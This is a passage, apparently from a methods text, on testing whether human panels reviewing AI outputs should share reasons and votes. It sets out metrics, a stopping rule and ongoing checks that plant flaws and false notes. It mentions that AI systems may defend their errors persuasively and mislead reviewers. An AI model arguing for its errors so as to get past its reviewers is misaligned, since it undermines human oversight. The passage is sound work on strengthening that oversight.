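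The organiser should also record how often reviewers accept true and false notes, how much accuracy changes overall, and how often unanimous verdicts are right before and after the exchange. If reviewers find fewer of the flaws that the notes don't mention, that would suggest the notes draw attention away from the rest of the output. Confidence ratings and the time spent on each output would show whether reviewers are becoming surer without checking more.

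After a trial large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit, the organisation should stop sharing reasons unless the reasons-only panels had a lower error cost than the panels that reconsidered alone. A tie should count against sharing because it takes extra work to organise. If sharing reasons helps but adding votes removes the benefit, the organisation should keep the reasons and hide the votes. It should judge each kind of item separately, since sharing could improve judgments about faulty citations but worsen those about risk estimates.

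A good result may not last, because reviewers gain experience and new AI systems may make different errors or defend them more persuasively. The organisation should keep planting a few flaws and false notes in ordinary work, and suspend the exchange if reviewers begin to accept too many false claims. In the example with c = 3, that would be more than about 35% of them.
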